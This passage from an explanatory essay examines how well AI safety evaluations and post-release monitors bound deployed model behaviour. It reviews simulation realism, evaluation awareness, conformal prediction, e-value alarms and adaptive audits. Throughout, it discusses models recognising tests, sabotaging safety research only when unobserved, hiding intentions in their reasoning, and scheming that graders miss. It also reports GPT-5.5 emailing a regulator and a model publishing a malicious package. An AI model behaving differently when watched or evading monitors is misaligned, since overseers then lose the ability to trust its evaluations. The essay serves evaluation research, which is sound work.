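At 11.6%, the distance was at least 0.52, though part of that may be because GPT-5.4 wrote the real continuations and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones. At 49.5%, the lower bound is close to zero, so it barely constrains the distance. The team had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge. GPT-5.5, the model under test, was newer than the judge and may have been able to detect differences the judge missed. There is better evidence from GPT-5.4, which misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real sessions.

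Because outside evaluators don't have access to private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the chat experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, only slightly better than chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with more models, reports a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and actual rates. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, which is rare in old chats. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error across the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Public data can therefore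 support a rough estimate for ordinary chat, but not a tight limit on what agents will do.

### Tasks that exist only as tests

Replay works for requests that users already make. But evaluators also want to know what a model would do if it could sabotage safety research or escape oversight, and ordinary traffic contains few such opportunities. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself.

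The researchers built a simulated version of Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran it on tasks taken from their own institute's use of the real agent. When models had to pick the simulation from a pair, most did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time. By the formula above, the distance is at least 0.13. When the same simulation offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could tell it from real use, often because the stakes were unusually high. The researchers found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might commit it only when confident it would not be caught.

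Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task itself may undermine a test less. If the same tasks came up in deployment, the model would suspect a test there too, and would presumably behave the same way. This argument is right but incomplete, because a real sabotage opportunity may come with months of project history that a test lacks. Evaluators can't compare test contexts with real ones until developers give models such work.

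*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such scenarios more convincing. In its audits, one model played the users and tools while another was tested. A copy of the tested model criticised each planned move and chose the most realistic version. The tested model then compared whole audits with 20 real conversations. The last column applies the same formula, treating those 20 conversations as representative of deployment.

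| Tested model | Audits judged more real than deployment | After refinement | Distance is still at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.65 |

The real conversations came from WildChat, so some of the distance reflects the difference between chat and agentic work. But in a separate experiment on coding tasks, placing Opus 4.8 in a real coding tool such as Claude Code raised its figure only from 2% to 3%.

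More realism can also make a test serve its purpose less well. The refined audits followed their original instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticism mentioned the audit's goal only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The refined audits found different failures. Sonnet 4.6 refused the openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits but went along with harm hidden in routine work in the refined ones. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the refined audits, partly because they lacked the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic action, such as emailing a regulator.

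*LURE* combines the two approaches by replaying a realistic agent session and adding the test request at the end. Its developer, Ivanov, reports that the resulting tests were indistinguishable from production data. Again, this result shows only how particular detectors performed. If no user would make the final request in that situation, the request reveals the test, however authentic the preceding session is.

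### What a perfect replay would still miss

Even a perfect replay of past conversations would not be a fair sample of future ones. Users bring new requests to a new model, particularly if it can do things the old one couldn't. They also adapt to its answers over several turns, but the simulation generates only one reply. In OpenAI's data, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. Using the most recent conversations should reduce the error, but they still won't include requests that nobody has made yet.

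The method can't reliably detect rare catastrophes. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting with importance weights, but this requires knowing which conversations are risky.

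The forecasts also predict what the grader will report, which may differ from what the model does. If the grader misses the same deception before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. Some categories depend on reading the model's reasoning, so a model that learned to conceal its intentions there could lower both the forecast and the apparent deployment rate.

### A weaker check in the Beam report

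The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the AI company Reflection, borrows one part of OpenAI's approach. Reflection had another model search Beam's reasoning and answers for statements that Beam was being tested. Except in the jailbreak test, such statements were about as common in Reflection's safety tests as in Beam's responses to deployment prompts. Reflection attributes the exception to Beam pointing out that a user is attempting a jailbreak, which may be useful.

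The "deployment prompts" came from WildChat, not from Beam's own users. Beam is a model for coding and agentic work, where Sheahan and Carroll found WildChat least representative. Checking whether a model mentions being tested is also a much less sensitive way to detect awareness than asking it directly. In one group of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in only 1.2% of samples, although it classified at least 98.9% of them as tests when asked. Reflection itself says that silence doesn't show that a model is unaware, which agrees with Heidari and colleagues' findings. The comparison can expose an obviously artificial test, but it can't provide the upper limit on the distance that a guarantee needs.

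Before calculating how often Beam tried to escape control, Reflection also removed audits in which a judge rated Beam as evaluation-aware. This does not remove audits that Beam recognised as tests without showing it.

In another project, Reflection tests Beam through ordinary use in one real business instead of a simulation. Beam runs a vending business in the cafeteria of the company's New York office, where it chooses suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Spending limits and human approval of bank transfers restrict the damage it can do, so the evaluators also count what it attempts.

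## Can monitoring after release restore the guarantee?

After release, every new case comes from deployment, so an evaluator no longer has to ask whether the cases resemble deployment. The evaluator can watch for errors and correct the system as they appear. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction rule with a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of cases, without requiring exchangeability or importance weights.

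### A threshold that follows the errors

Gibbs and Candès adjust the error level from which they compute the conformal threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, analyse a version that adjusts the threshold itself. Suppose conformity scores lie between 0 and B, and let qₜ be the threshold in round t. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most qₜ. Once the true answer is known, the rule is

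qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, an error raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one error.

The proof of the guarantee has three steps.

1. The threshold can't run away. Once it reaches B, the set contains every possible answer, so the next round can't be an error and the threshold falls. Below 0 the set is empty, so the next round must be an error and the threshold rises. The threshold therefore stays between −ηα and B + η(1 − α), a range of width B + η.
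2. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the threshold has moved by η × (number of errors − αT) in total.
3. That movement is at most B + η, so the number of errors differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η. The average error rate differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT).

With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the number of errors is always within 21 of its target. Over 10,000 rounds with α = 0.1, the target is 1,000 errors, so the total is between 979 and 1,021, and the error rate is within 0.21 percentage points of 10%.

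The proof does not use probability, so the bound would hold even if an adversary knew the threshold and chose each case to do the most damage, or if users and developers reacted to every update.

Gibbs and Candès tested their version on the volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed error level, coverage over two-year windows was sometimes far from 90%, as it was for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain in the four examples they plot. They chose those four because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive rule did well on all 12.

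### What an average over time leaves out

The guarantee allows errors to cluster. The proof also applies to any stretch within the 10,000 rounds, but the 21 extra errors raise the error rate more in a shorter stretch. In 100 consecutive rounds, an adversary can cause as many as 30 errors, three times the target rate. Errors can also cluster in one kind of case, as they can with ordinary conformal prediction.

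A procedure can meet a long-run coverage target without using the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that outputs the largest possible set in the first 90% of rounds and the smallest in the rest. Over 10,000 rounds, this can mean 9,000 sets that are certain to contain the right answer, followed by 1,000 errors in a row. The "Trivial Predictor" in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) spreads the empty sets evenly instead. Its average coverage matches the target exactly at the end of every cycle, but its sets are useless. Long-run coverage is therefore of little use unless the evaluator also reports the size of the sets.

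The rule also needs the true answer in every round. If reviewers check 20% of the rounds and find errors in 10% of those, the overall error rate could be anything from 2% to 82%. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) points out that the data don't record errors in unchecked rounds, so a guarantee for all rounds requires an assumption that links the unchecked rounds to the checked ones. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the system receives the true answer only when it requests it instead of making a prediction, so none of its prediction sets can be checked against the true answer.

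### What long-run coverage costs when nothing is wrong

The method that protects against adversaries can make coverage unstable when there is no adversary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with a constant step size, the threshold gives 0% coverage infinitely often and 100% coverage infinitely often, even when the model is fixed and the cases are drawn independently from one distribution. Shrinking the steps over time makes coverage settle at the target, but it weakens the bound for arbitrary sequences. If the step in round t is t^(−0.6), the bound after 10,000 rounds is 5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the constant step size.

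In November, *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) showed how much of this drawback is unavoidable. The paper compares a procedure with an ideal one that knows the data distribution and has exactly 90% coverage in every round. It measures the difference between them as the expected number of rounds in which only one of their sets contains the true answer.

Even the ideal procedure's error count varies from run to run. Over 10,000 rounds its standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30, so nearly half of all runs would end more than 21 errors away from the expected 1,000. A rule that always keeps the count within 21 of 1,000 therefore has to depart from the ideal sets.

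In general, Gui and colleagues require the average error rate after T rounds to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of α, so a larger β is a stricter limit. For β up to ½, the lowest possible cost grows like √T, the rate already needed to learn an unknown distribution. Above ½, it grows like T^β. Ignoring constants, the cost over 10,000 rounds is 100 rounds at β = ½ and about 630 at β = 0.7. At β = 1, the kind of limit a constant step size enforces, the cost remains a fixed share of all rounds however large T gets.

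The method with the smallest loss uses ordinary split conformal prediction unless the next result could break the limit. It outputs the full set if one more error would break the limit, and the empty set if one more success would. In simulations of 250,000 rounds, these interventions added almost no loss at β = 0.3. The adaptive rule with shrinking steps has a larger loss under the same kind of limit. Its loss grows like T^((1+β)/2), which at β = ½ and T = 10,000 gives 1,000 instead of 100.

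An empty set is a deliberate error, which no safety evaluator would want. The difficulty comes from limiting the error count both above and below. A version of the theorem with separate limits shows that an operator who caps only excess errors keeps the √T rate, however tight the cap. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) measures a related effect, how much larger the sets must be to keep the number of misses under its cap in every round.

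### Alarms that stay valid whenever one looks

Many AI systems have no threshold to adjust, and their operators mainly want to know whether the failure rate has risen above the certified rate. An operator who recomputes an ordinary 95% confidence limit after every case will eventually raise a false alarm, even if nothing has changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitor that avoids this problem.

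1. Before release, compute an upper confidence limit on the failure rate from labelled test cases.
2. After release, keep a lower confidence limit on the average failure rate so far. Build it so that the chance of its ever being too high, at any time, is at most δ/2.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance.

If the upper limit also has an error chance of δ/2, the monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The monitor ignores harmless shifts, and the failure rate may drift in any way. True labels can arrive late and for only some cases. The proof assumes that the graded cases are independent, but this can fail when a system adapts to its own data stream, as in *The Premise Is the Problem*.

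When the limit on the failure rate is fixed, an e-value (the running total from the licensing contract) gives a simpler alarm. Suppose the limit is 0.5%. The operator multiplies the total by 4 after each failure and by 0.985 after each pass, and raises the alarm when it reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. If the true failure rate is 2%, the alarm comes after 230 to 340 graded responses on average. If the operator grades one response in 100, users will have received roughly 500 to 700 failed responses by then.

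A monitor that tracks the average failure rate so far can be much slower. If the rate jumps to 2% after 100,000 responses at 0.1%, the average takes another 26,700 responses to rise above 0.5%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. Because so many tests will eventually produce a false alarm, the guarantee then covers the average time until one occurs. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the change may be in the prompts, the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves, user feedback or the refusal policy.

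### When the target is out of reach

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested risk control on language models that answer only when a confidence score is high enough. Kotte set the threshold on one dataset, such as news articles, and applied it to another, such as social media posts. The target was an average loss of at most 10% among the answers given. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and so did an adaptive one at each of seven step sizes. In the transfers that met the target, the models answered almost nothing.

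This is partly because the models were too inaccurate, with average losses between 40% and 84% on the new datasets. Suppose a system answers a share p of the inputs with an average loss of 10%. The model's loss over all inputs is highest if it would have got all the others completely wrong, which gives 0.1p + (1 − p). So however the threshold is updated, a model with an average loss of 40% must leave at least 33% of inputs unanswered to keep the loss on its answers to 10%, and a model with an average loss of 84% must leave at least 82% unanswered.

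The adaptive results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the update in the paper has the wrong sign. The system answers when its confidence exceeds the threshold, but the rule lowers the threshold when the loss is too high, so errors lead to more answers. As expected from such a rule, the adaptive system answered at least 90% of inputs with an average loss above 40% in half the transfers. Correcting the sign would still not keep the loss among answered inputs at the 10% target, because the rule counts an unanswered input as a loss of zero and steers the average over all inputs towards 10%. If that average is 10% and the system answers half the inputs, the average loss among its answers is 20%.

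Kotte also tested a monitor with full feedback, which receives the correct output even for inputs it declined to answer. For each threshold, it keeps an upper limit on the loss among past inputs above that threshold, and it answers only where the limit is below the target. It certified none of the 16 transfers and answered nothing, so it never violated the target. On easier streams it answered 65% to 97% of inputs, but reaching 97% required relaxing the target to 40%.

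Kotte proves that without full feedback, any procedure that ever answers can fail. An adversary waits for the first answer and makes it wrong, so the loss among answers is 100%. But the same adversary defeats the full-feedback monitor, which also has to decide whether to answer before it learns the outcome. Neither kind of feedback can therefore guarantee that the next answer is right. The theorem for the full-feedback monitor limits the average risk of past inputs above the threshold, including those the monitor left unanswered.

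### Audits that follow a hunch

Human auditors search for failures rather than grading whatever arrives, as monitors usually do. They often examine only 10 to 50 cases, choose each one based on the last, and stop when they feel sure. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show how to draw valid conclusions from such an audit.

The auditor tests the hypothesis that the system reaches a required accuracy in every group that makes up at least a share ε of inputs. In each round, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a random case from it and updates an e-value, which starts at 1. Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that the true figure is 60%. Each error then multiplies the e-value by 0.40/0.17, or 2.35, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83, or 0.72. Four errors in five cases bring the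 e-value to 22, enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. If every group is at least 83% accurate, the expected factor is at most one whichever group the auditor picks, so the false alarm rate stays at or below 5% even if the auditor chooses groups on a hunch or stops early.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which ones they were. In another experiment, with artificially weakened answers to science questions, an auditor who knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 cases.

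A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Zhou and colleagues treat it as rejecting a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing group within m cases. They prove that no valid test of this hypothesis does better than chance before all m cases are used, so an audit can end early only by failing the system. Auditors with weak strategies often passed systems that had a planted flaw. These passes were formally correct, since the systems had survived those particular audits, but they are little evidence of robustness. The method corrects for the auditor's adaptive choices but not for the model's, so if the model recognises the audit cases, a pass describes only its behaviour under test.

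### Is it still the certified model?

A certificate can also lapse because the developer changes the model. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this that requires only the ability to send prompts. The certified version and the current one answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each response, for example for toxicity. In each round, the auditor bets that a small neural network, trained on the earlier rounds, can tell the two sets of ratings apart. The auditor concludes that the model has changed when the winnings reach 20 times the stake, and can set a tolerance so that small changes don't count.

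The researchers fine-tuned three small open-weight models to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts almost 80% of the time. Comparing each original model with itself produced false alarms less than 5% of the time. Few regulators could repeat a full safety evaluation after every update, so a test that needs so few prompts is useful.

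Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, and that deception and sandbagging are hard to score. A pass shows only that the ratings on these prompts have stayed about the same. If the certified model behaved better in tests than in deployment, a faithful copy of it will still pass. An altered model will also pass if it recognises the audit prompts and answers them as before.

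### Which reactions does monitoring catch?

Monitoring ordinary use avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a test. Leaked items, tuned scores and test recognition all make a model look better before release than it is afterwards, and a monitor can detect the difference without identifying the cause. In the earlier example, the developer claimed a scheming rate below 10%, but the rate in deployment was 25%. If a grader could recognise scheming, an e-value test with 25% as the alternative would reject the claim after an average of 32 to 43 deployment runs. Monitoring also detects how users and attackers react, but only after they have reacted.

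If the operator picks the cases to grade at random from the logs after the model has responded, no cue in the prompt can reveal which responses will be graded, and the graded cases are a fair sample of deployment by design. If the operator grades only cases from certain customers or involving certain tools, the model may be able to tell that it is being graded, which would make the monitoring another recognisable test.

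Random selection doesn't help when the grader can't recognise the failure. A grader who catches one in five cases of scheming would record a rate of 5% when the true rate is 25%, and an alarm set at 10% would probably never sound. An adaptive threshold does worse, because it counts every missed failure as a success and loosens. It would settle at a recorded error rate of 10%, when the true rate could be 50%. An operator who knew the grader's detection rate could correct for it, but scheming is covert by definition, and nobody can count the cases that every grader missed.

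Every method here also relies on observed failures, so it can't prevent the first one. That is acceptable for a wrong label or a needless refusal, but not when a single failure does serious damage, as when Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The operator has to guard against such failures by limiting what one action can do, as Reflection did by requiring human approval for Beam's bank transfers.
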